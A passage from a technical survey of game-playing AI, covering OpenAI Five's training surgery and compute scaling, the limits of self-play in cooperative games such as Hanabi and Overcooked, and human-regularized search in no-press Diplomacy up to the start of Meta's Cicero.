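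### Surgery: changing the network during training

Dota 2's publisher updates the game frequently, and the OpenAI team kept adding heroes, items and inputs. Restarting training after every change would have been too expensive, so Berner and colleagues developed "surgery", a set of methods for altering a network without losing its skill.

The simplest case is a new input, such as the time until certain creatures appear. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx from its existing inputs x. The developers add columns of zeros to W for the new inputs, so that

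[W 0] × [x, new inputs] = Wx

and the agent plays exactly as before. If the new inputs are useful, training gradually moves their weights away from zero.

When the team doubled the size of the network's memory in August 2018, it set the new weights to the largest random values that did not noticeably weaken play. If the weights had started at zero, the new units would all have been identical, and training could never have made them different.

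The team had to introduce new actions gradually. When the network suddenly took control of buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, it used the action worse than the rules that had controlled it before. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. To avoid this, the team introduced such changes in only a few games at first and slowed the rollout if the agent's rating fell.

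The team performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. One game update came eight days before the match against the world champions, too late to train a new agent.

To check how much time and computing surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues then trained Rerun from scratch with the final version of the game and the network. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the championship match. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 calculations a second. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, even though surgery had let OpenAI Five keep improving through every change.

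Despite this comparison, the team had good reason not to start over each time. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, and Rerun relied on what the team had learned from the first run. But Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the environment is ready from the start.

### Matches against professionals

OpenAI Five's record against strong players from August 2018 was as follows.

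| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0 | 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

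Two wins over OG prove little by themselves, because an evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time. The twelve straight wins over four professional teams since October are stronger evidence. All of these results are for a restricted version of the game. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions?* notes that the match against OG used altered rules and hero selection instead of Captains Mode, the traditional format. Later that month, the public Arena gave far more people a chance to look for weaknesses.

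### Was scale enough?

OpenAI attributed its turnaround since the 2018 defeats to training with eight times as much compute. Its developers had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

OpenAI's own figures suggest that changes besides extra compute mattered too. If the final agent used about 800 petaflop/s-days, the August 2018 agent used about 100. The final agent won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but lost to Rerun, which used only about 150. Both matchups favoured the newer agent, since the older one had trained partly or wholly on earlier versions of the game. Even so, much of the progress probably came from the larger network, better inputs and better training settings.

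More computing also brought diminishing returns in the early training tests. Processing eight times as much data in each update required about eight times as many machines but made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Berner and colleagues found that using stale or repeated data could slow learning enough to outweigh this gain.

The experiments support the claim that a standard algorithm with enough computing power can master long games when it has a fast simulator, well-chosen rewards and rules for some of the decisions. Berner and colleagues suggest more broadly that their methods could solve any two-team, zero-sum contest that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations, but they did not test this on a second game.

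Later research gives some support to the idea that longer horizons need more compute but not a new kind of algorithm. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) studied how the best network size grows with training compute. In one-against-one Dota 2, it grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best network was nearly six times as large.

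One experiment isolated the effect of the horizon with a simple task in which an agent labels handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct answer. It varied how many steps of later rewards the learning algorithm credited to each label, from 1 to 256. This mostly changed the constant multiplier in the power law relating compute budget to network size, and left the exponent about the same. But each digit was independent of the agent's earlier answers, so a longer horizon added only irrelevant rewards. In Dota 2, an early decision can affect the rest of the game, so the agent has to discover plans as well as ignore irrelevant rewards.

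It is hard to know in advance whether more compute will help in a new environment. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small training runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute in two single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax. Predictions based on average reward were poor because it does not rise smoothly with skill. The predictions worked when they instead compared agents by how often one scored higher than another on the same levels.

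Even then, in Craftax the best network size did not always grow with the budget. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and argue that scaling is not predictable in every environment.

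## More than two players, or partners: why self-play alone can fail

Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver keeps left or right. If both choose the same side, each scores 1. If they choose differently, they crash and each scores −1. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. A program that trains against itself settles on one of them and then scores 1 in every game with itself. But if a program that learned to keep left meets one that learned to keep right, they crash every time. If half of all training runs end at each equilibrium, programs from separate runs average 0 together, the same as if they chose sides at random.

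In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy x\* guarantees at least the equilibrium score w, whatever policy y it meets. On the road, both players score u(x, y). The second player still cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, but here this means

u(x\*, y) ≤ w for every y

The equilibrium score is therefore the most that x\* can earn, and nothing guarantees a minimum with an unfamiliar partner.

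*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that another player's mistake can help a program in competition but hurt it in cooperation. In the competitive game, the program plans for 3 points against good play and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 points with good play but gets 1 if its partner makes a mistake.

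### Offers that people refuse

In the road game, the players have to arrive at the same equilibrium, a problem called equilibrium selection. The ultimatum game adds another difficulty, because people may not behave like the copy of itself that a program trains against. *The Ultimatum Game* describes a game in which one player proposes how to split \$100 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

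A responder who cares only about money accepts \$1 out of \$100, so a program that trains against one learns to keep \$99. But people tend to reject splits they consider unfair. Suppose they accept \$1 one time in ten and \$40 nine times in ten. Offering \$1 then earns 0.1 × 99 = \$9.90 on average, while offering \$40 earns 0.9 × 60 = \$54. More self-play would not correct the mistake, because the program's copy never refuses.

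The game has other equilibria. If the responder refuses anything under \$40 and the proposer offers exactly \$40, neither gains by changing strategy alone. But a proposer who has learned to offer \$20 gets nothing from this responder.

### Coalitions

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the scores always add up to zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed a simple case in 1944, in which each player secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, each gains half a point and the third loses a point, and otherwise nobody scores.

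If Ann and Bob name each other, Carl loses a point whatever he does. This is an equilibrium because neither Ann nor Bob can gain by switching, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Carl can therefore play his part in an equilibrium and still lose every round. Unlike the drivers, these players cannot agree on a rule that suits everyone, because every successful pair leaves someone out.

Diplomacy, which has seven players, has this problem. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues contrast Diplomacy with Go, poker and StarCraft, where reinforcement learning is simpler to apply in a principled way because those games are purely adversarial.

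### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. The game ends after three mistakes. Good players also use conventions, which give a hint a meaning beyond what it literally reveals.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs (cross-play). In one case, an agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner treated the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

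### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices that a stranger could just as easily make differently. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the other is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but two strangers who each choose this way match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

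Other-Play finds this answer by maximizing

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. A convention such as "red means discard" then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue.

This raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their cards were playable also helped, and combining the two changes raised the average to 22.07.

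Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee good results with people.

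Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention still works when the colours are shuffled, so Other-Play did not remove it. Other-Play also cannot solve the road game, because left and right are interchangeable and every policy averages 0 under relabelling. The drivers need something outside the rules, such as a law or a habit. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, supply such a cue by encouraging agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, which helps if their partners find those objects conspicuous too.

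*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) takes a stricter approach. At its first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions lowered the score by about 3.5 points with familiar partners and raised it by about 3 with unfamiliar ones. At later levels, agents assume that their partner plays like the level before, which brings conventions back in a predictable order.

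### Modelling people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues modelled human partners directly. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for shared points. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and trained an agent to cooperate with that network.

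Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three types of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both the self-play agent and an agent trained within a population in three kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of two pots. When a person filled the other pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from its own.

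The advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. The method also depends on the quality of the human model, which was poor in two kitchens.

### Training with varied partners

Fictitious co-play (FCP) avoids human data by training an agent with many self-play agents, including partly trained versions that play less skilfully. It relies on some of these partners behaving like real people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where this fails. A person wanted to make tomato soup, but the FCP agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. Its training partners had all played for points, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences.

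Other methods make the partners differ more deliberately. The agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained with partners that follow distinct conventions. In a study of 25 people playing one kitchen layout, it was the only one of four agents to score above the average people reached with an expert human partner. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) identifies during play which of several learned strategies its partner resembles, so it depends on the partner resembling one of them.

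*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared the main remedies in two-player Hanabi. The test partners were networks trained on 101,096 games from the website hanab.live to play like people.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Varied partners (FCP) | None | 14.01 |
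| Training with a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 |
| Training with a human model | 101,096 | 22.59 |

Other-Play's median score was 19, well above its average, because games with three mistakes scored zero in this test and pulled the average down. Off-Belief Learning beat a model of human play built from a small collection of games. The model built from the full collection did better still, but the test partners had learned from the same games, which gave it an advantage. Those games came from one community with a shared set of conventions, so the ranking might change with other players.

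A test with real people also favoured human data. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents built on human games outscored human experts when the agents and the experts each played with a wide range of strangers. Experts still did better than the agents when their partners were other experts.

### Why Pluribus and OpenAI Five succeeded

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without any theoretical guarantee, but coalitions have little opportunity to form in hold'em because most hands soon come down to two players. Solly's results in Liar's Poker suggest that self-play can also work when several players stay involved, but players in that game try to outbid their opponents and, as in hold'em, have no partners to help.

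OpenAI Five is a more direct challenge because it played alongside people. In April 2019, OpenAI showed a match in which each team combined humans with copies of the program. During training, copies of the program had controlled every hero, and its developers were surprised by how well the mixed teams worked. Testers said they felt supported by their computer teammates and learned from them.

OpenAI published no measured comparison, such as the win rates of mixed teams and human teams of similar skill. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have come from the program's individual ability. A hero who fights well helps the team even if the teammates coordinate poorly. Dota 2 teammates also see the same parts of the map, so they need private signals less than Hanabi players, who depend on others to learn which cards they hold.

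### Noam Brown's argument and the replies

Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL, argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown* that self-play's success depends on the guarantee against losing that two-player zero-sum games offer. Without that guarantee, further training may only make a program better at playing with copies of itself. Bakhtin, Brown and their colleagues wrote in their 2022 Diplomacy paper that self-play alone is insufficient where a program has to cooperate with people.

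Recent results suggest that self-play can work better in cooperative games than early experiments implied. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used PPO with a larger reward for random play. Rudolph and colleagues found that researchers had set this reward too low in zero-sum games. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. The table shows Hanabi scores for agents paired with copies of themselves and with independently trained agents (cross-play).

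| Players | Small reward: same agent | Small reward: cross-play | Larger reward: same agent | Larger reward: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealized setting, a large enough reward for randomness leads every training run to the same policy, but that policy may be poor. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They share a gain of 10 points if he is right and a loss of 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send a signal with no agreed meaning, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game for 1 point. When the penalty was 3 points, the agents learned to show the animal and scored 7. When it was 8, showing the animal would still have earned 2 points, but the agents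 learned to end the game because Bob played so randomly during training that he often guessed wrong even after seeing the animal. In another cooperative game, Yokai, the cross-play gap closed only when the reward for randomness was so large that the agents could barely learn.

Such tests usually pair agents trained with the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this makes the tests too easy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the code. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different ones. Using the same code therefore seems reasonable for that game and method, but it does not show how agents would do with people.

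Varying the environment is another way to discourage narrow habits. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with software that can generate about 10^17 kitchens. Its self-play agent outscored agents trained with varied partners, in cross-play and when paired with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates some of this variety by blocking certain states during training instead of building new environments.

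Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a limit to this approach in a task much like the road game, where two agents score only by meeting at one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions. The combined method also scored highest when 73 people played Overcooked with the agents in two kitchens not used in training.

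These results count against the broad claim that self-play fails whenever a program needs partners. All of these agents learned without human games, and Brown helped to develop Off-Belief Learning. His argument is strongest where the rules leave several equally good choices and people have already settled on one. A program cannot learn from self-play alone which side of the road a country drives on, or how low an offer must be before its people refuse it.

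## Diplomacy without messages: planning that stays close to human play

Diplomacy players compete for the same territory, but they can rarely take much without help from a rival. A strong program has to outplay people and recognize when they are offering to cooperate. In no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, players can communicate only through the orders they give their units.

### Rules and scoring

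The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey each start with three or four centres and the same number of units. Capturing centres lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins.

Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot drive out another by itself. But if an army in Paris attacks Burgundy with support from an army in Marseille, the attack has strength two and beats an unsupported defender. The support order must name that exact move, and it fails if someone attacks Marseille.

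Players have so few units that they usually need support from other players' units. Two allies who want Burgundy face a problem like that of the drivers on the narrow road, because the attack fails if both move or both give support. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players signal their intentions, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance or by moving units into a threatening position to declare war.

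Many games end in an agreed draw. A common scoring system then gives each survivor a share proportional to the square of their centre count. Survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

### Imitation and search

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games and trained a network, DipNet, to predict the players' orders. Its input includes the previous turn's orders as well as the board, since those orders help show who is allied with whom. DipNet predicts the orders for a player's units one at a time. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders when given the correct orders for the earlier units, but only 23.5% of players' complete sets of orders.

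According to Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), further training through self-play made DipNet stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitate people. Anthony and colleagues reduced this drift away from human play with a version of fictitious play, and their program was stronger than programs trained only by imitation. Programs that search during play did better still.

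SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) present in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, learned an imitation policy from 46,148 online games, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings. On each turn it works as follows:

1. It lists the most probable sets of orders for every player, usually five sets for each unit the player has.
2. To score a combination of orders, it plays on for two or three rounds of movement with the imitation policy, then applies a value network trained on human games.
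3. It runs regret matching for all seven players over these lists and plays its own part of the result.

SearchBot therefore optimizes only the current turn and assumes everyone will follow the imitation policy afterwards. Regret matching does not guarantee an equilibrium with seven players, but it worked well here. In 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot's average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. It ranked 17th among 901 players.

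### DORA: learning from scratch

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether a program needs human games at all, which DipNet and SearchBot could not show. Their program, DORA, started from random play and used no human games or shaped rewards.

DORA's training resembles AlphaZero's, with regret matching in place of tree search. One network proposes sets of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of positions. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among 50 proposals per player, looking one turn ahead. The proposal network then learns to predict the equilibrium policy, and the value network learns to predict its value.

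A good set of orders may be so unusual that the network never proposes it. In one game, only two of Austria's roughly four million possible sets of orders would dislodge a French army. The program, playing France, had considered neither, but human players quickly saw the danger. DORA therefore makes small changes to the orders of neighbouring units in its best candidates and adds the variant that scores best against the current equilibrium. In a test on a two-player version of the game, this raised its Elo rating from 927 to 1,023. Trying completely random orders raised it only to 956.

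That version, France against Austria, keeps the map and the huge number of possible orders but restores the guarantee of two-player zero-sum games. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one. The players could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices. It was still exploitable, since an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained solely to beat it won 90.5% of games.

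They also trained a seven-player version of DORA and a similar program that started from networks trained on human games. The table shows the score of one copy of a program playing against six copies of another.

| Single program | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
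| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Program started from human games | 0.5% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program started from human games | 2.2% |

The programs seem to have settled on different equilibria, and an outsider does badly in each. This would explain DORA's below-average score among SearchBots even if DORA was not a weak player. If the two DORA runs had learned compatible ways of playing, each would have scored about 14.3% among copies of the other. The program that started from human games also did extremely well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs.

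Incompatible habits may not fully explain DORA's weaknesses. The seven-player version had a smaller network than the two-player version and relied on rougher approximations. Three Diplomacy experts who later reviewed its games criticized its tactics as well as its cooperation, and one saw easily avoidable blunders even when DORA was working alone. DORA is strong evidence that self-play from scratch can fail to learn how people play, but it doesn't show how well such training could do at its best.

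### piKL: a penalty for unusual play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method called piKL, which is human-regularized: it penalizes a policy for departing from one learned by imitating people. Each player in the search tries to maximize

expected score − λ KL(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is the imitation policy and KL is again the distance between them. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty. Against fixed opponents, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

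τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

Suppose people choose one action, with value 0, 90% of the time and another, with value 1, 10% of the time. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272, so the second action's probability is 0.272 / 1.172, or 23%.

| λ | Probability of the usual action | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

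In Diplomacy, an action's value depends on what the other players do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it samples an action for every player, updates each action's average value against the other players' choices so far, and recalculates every player's policy.

Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so useful values of λ are small. If people choose one action 1,000 times as often as another, piKL plays the rare action more often than the common one only when its expected score exceeds the common one's by more than λ × ln 1,000, or about 6.9λ. That threshold is 0.69 at λ = 0.1, which is most of the score for a win, and 0.007 at λ = 0.001.

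Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, piKL scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and predicted human orders better. In games with a mixed group of programs, piKL averaged 32.9%, while similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the penalty did not visibly lower the score.

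Search can also make a model of human play more accurate. In chess, a network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves on its own and 54.3% with a small search added. The gain was larger for strong players than for weak ones, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because strong players plan further ahead.

### Diplodocus: a human model and a strong reply

With a single λ, piKL assumes that everyone departs from typical play to the same degree. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values, a method they call DiL-piKL. The higher a player's λ, the more closely the player follows human habits instead of searching for the best action.

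The mixture gives serious mistakes a higher probability than a single λ does. In the example above, if a player is equally likely to have λ = 1 or λ = 0.1, the player chooses the better action 62% of the time. A single λ of about 0.37 gives the same figure. If the better action were worth 3 instead of 1, the single λ would predict a mistake only 0.3% of the time, and the mixture 15% of the time.

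The program plays with a low λ, although its search assumes that the other players expect its λ to come from the full distribution. In the experiments, the search drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, and the program then played with λ = 0.0001. On the opening turn it used higher values, which made its openings more varied and human-like.

The training method, RL-DiL-piKL, puts this search into DORA's self-play loop. Its networks start from imitation, and the human policy in the penalty stays fixed. In each training game, the program draws a λ at random and plays the corresponding policy. Because the proposal network trains on policies with different values of λ, it learns to propose both typical human orders and stronger ones. The value network learns what positions are worth when the players are human-like but make fewer blunders than the imitation policy. This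 matters in positions where only accurate defence prevents a loss.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In games with a mixed group of programs, the two versions averaged 29% and 28% respectively, while a retrained version of the program that started from human games averaged 20% and a retrained DORA 13%. But six of the eight programs in the group were piKL-style or best-response agents built on human imitation, so the test may have favoured Diplodocus. Using DiL-piKL only during play, with networks trained purely on human games, made little difference. Most of the improvement required using it in training as well.

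### The tournament

In the test with people, 62 participants, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, and the players knew a program was present but not which power it controlled. Four programs played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had learned a best response to the imitation policy.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Standard error | Games |
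|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 players, human and computer, with at least five games. Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every other player with more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in a single game.

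Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, with Diplodocus-High ahead by 14 points, or almost three standard errors. Its lead over BRBot and the best people is much less certain. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that it played at expert level or above in this group, not that it was better than the best human players. A contractor also mistakenly ended some of the first 80 or so games early.

The three experts reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another "very weak". One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before its earlier signals could produce results. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing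 the same alliance after the other player had declined it.

### Signs of failure

SearchBot scored only 1.1% when it played against six copies of DORA. That result shows how well an outsider copes with DORA's habits, but it doesn't show how well DORA would play with people. The more useful test places one copy of the new program among six human-like players. Without a good model of human play, developers can at least test cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together, as in Hanabi.

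Longer training can also make the problem worse. The program that started from human games scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Like AlphaStar without its penalty, it gradually lost the benefit of its human starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked drift by measuring how often each program's most probable orders matched those in about 630 human games held out of training. DORA moved away from human play as training continued, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and still matched human orders at a high rate.

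Prediction accuracy alone does not measure strength. The program that started from human games predicted 37.8% of human orders, not far above DORA's 29.1%, but its score in games against SearchBots was more than three times DORA's.

### Human data and the limits on strength

Diplodocus learned its imitation policy from about 46,000 online games, including games with messages. Training used only orders by the better-rated half of players and shuffled the labels of the seven powers to extract more data from each game. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report results with fewer games, so the minimum number needed is unknown. DORA, which used no human games, scored about as well as an average participant in the tournament.

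The penalty probably did little to limit Diplodocus's strength. At λ = 0.0001, an action that people choose a million times less often than another needs only 0.0014 more expected score to make up the difference. The list of candidate actions may be a tighter limit, because the search considers at most 30 sets of orders per player, all proposed by the network. Diplodocus also trained without DORA's method for discovering unusual orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues found unnecessary once they used the human policy.

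Diplodocus found moves that people avoid. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an experienced player named Zijlstra recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of his home centres early on. People often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra said the program "really pushed the skill ceiling" of no-press play. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the small penalty for departing from human play. A program kept close to past human play could still struggle if people changed their habits, and the tournament did not test this.

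### Language-model players

Later researchers have tried general-purpose language models. In a simplified single-player test from *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished the game. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes a language model to make strategic decisions in Diplomacy.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game. Its main benchmark allows messages, but the paper also tests two models, o3 and Kimi-K2, without them. The model under test always plays France, against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. France was the most favourable starting position in the Diplodocus tournament, so these scores can be compared with one another but not with Diplodocus's 27% against people.

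## Diplomacy with messages: Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players can discuss anything in private messages before they write their orders, and no agreement is binding. A program that trains only against copies of itself has no reason to use words as people do. If two copies score more when one supports the other's attack on Burgundy, any message that reliably brings that support will earn the reward, whether it is an English sentence or random letters. This is the problem of private conventions again, with far more possible conventions. In their Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that such a program would almost certainly not end up using English.

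Promises add another difficulty. Suppose England gains 2 points by withdrawing from a fight if France also withdraws, but loses 3 if France attacks instead. If England believes France's promise to withdraw with probability p, it expects to gain from withdrawing only when 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60%. Self-play provides no information about how people read messages or how often others have betrayed them, and what it takes to convince a person to that degree depends on both.

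Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Meta's program Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero learned from human games how to write messages and used self-play only for strategy.

### Tying messages to moves

Meta obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in all. Bakhtin and colleagues took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and trained it to predict each message from the conversation, the board and recent orders.

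A model that only imitates messages may write something plausible but unrelated to the program's plans. Cicero's dialogue model therefore also receives an "intent", a list of the orders that the sender and recipient are expected to give. In one position where Cicero played England, the model wrote to France asking for support in Belgium when the plan was to take it, and offering support when the plan was to help France take it.

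The records of human games did not include the players' intents, and their final orders were unreliable substitutes because players lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which the player was most likely to have lied. To find these turns, they estimated how likely complaints such as "you lied to me last turn" were in the next turn. For every message, they then used the model to predict which orders would follow if the conversation ended there in agreement. On a test set of 194 messages, 97% of the predictions included the orders discussed, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

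Two expert players, both members of the team, rated messages written for 126 situations without knowing which model had written them.

| What the model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even with all three inputs, about one message in eight contradicted the board, so Cicero also needed filters.

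### Planning from the conversation

To predict what people will do, Cicero starts with an imitation policy that uses both the board and the conversation. On its own, this policy is easy to manipulate. In one position, it gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the policy now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the policy had learned to predict the move from the thanks rather than from the agreement that causes it.

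Cicero therefore uses the imitation policy as the human reference in piKL, the search method that penalizes departures from human play. Its predictions follow the conversation unless a player would do much better with another move. Because conversations are private, Cicero predicts each opponent's orders separately, using only its own messages with that player. It then combines the predictions and chooses the action a that maximizes

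expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

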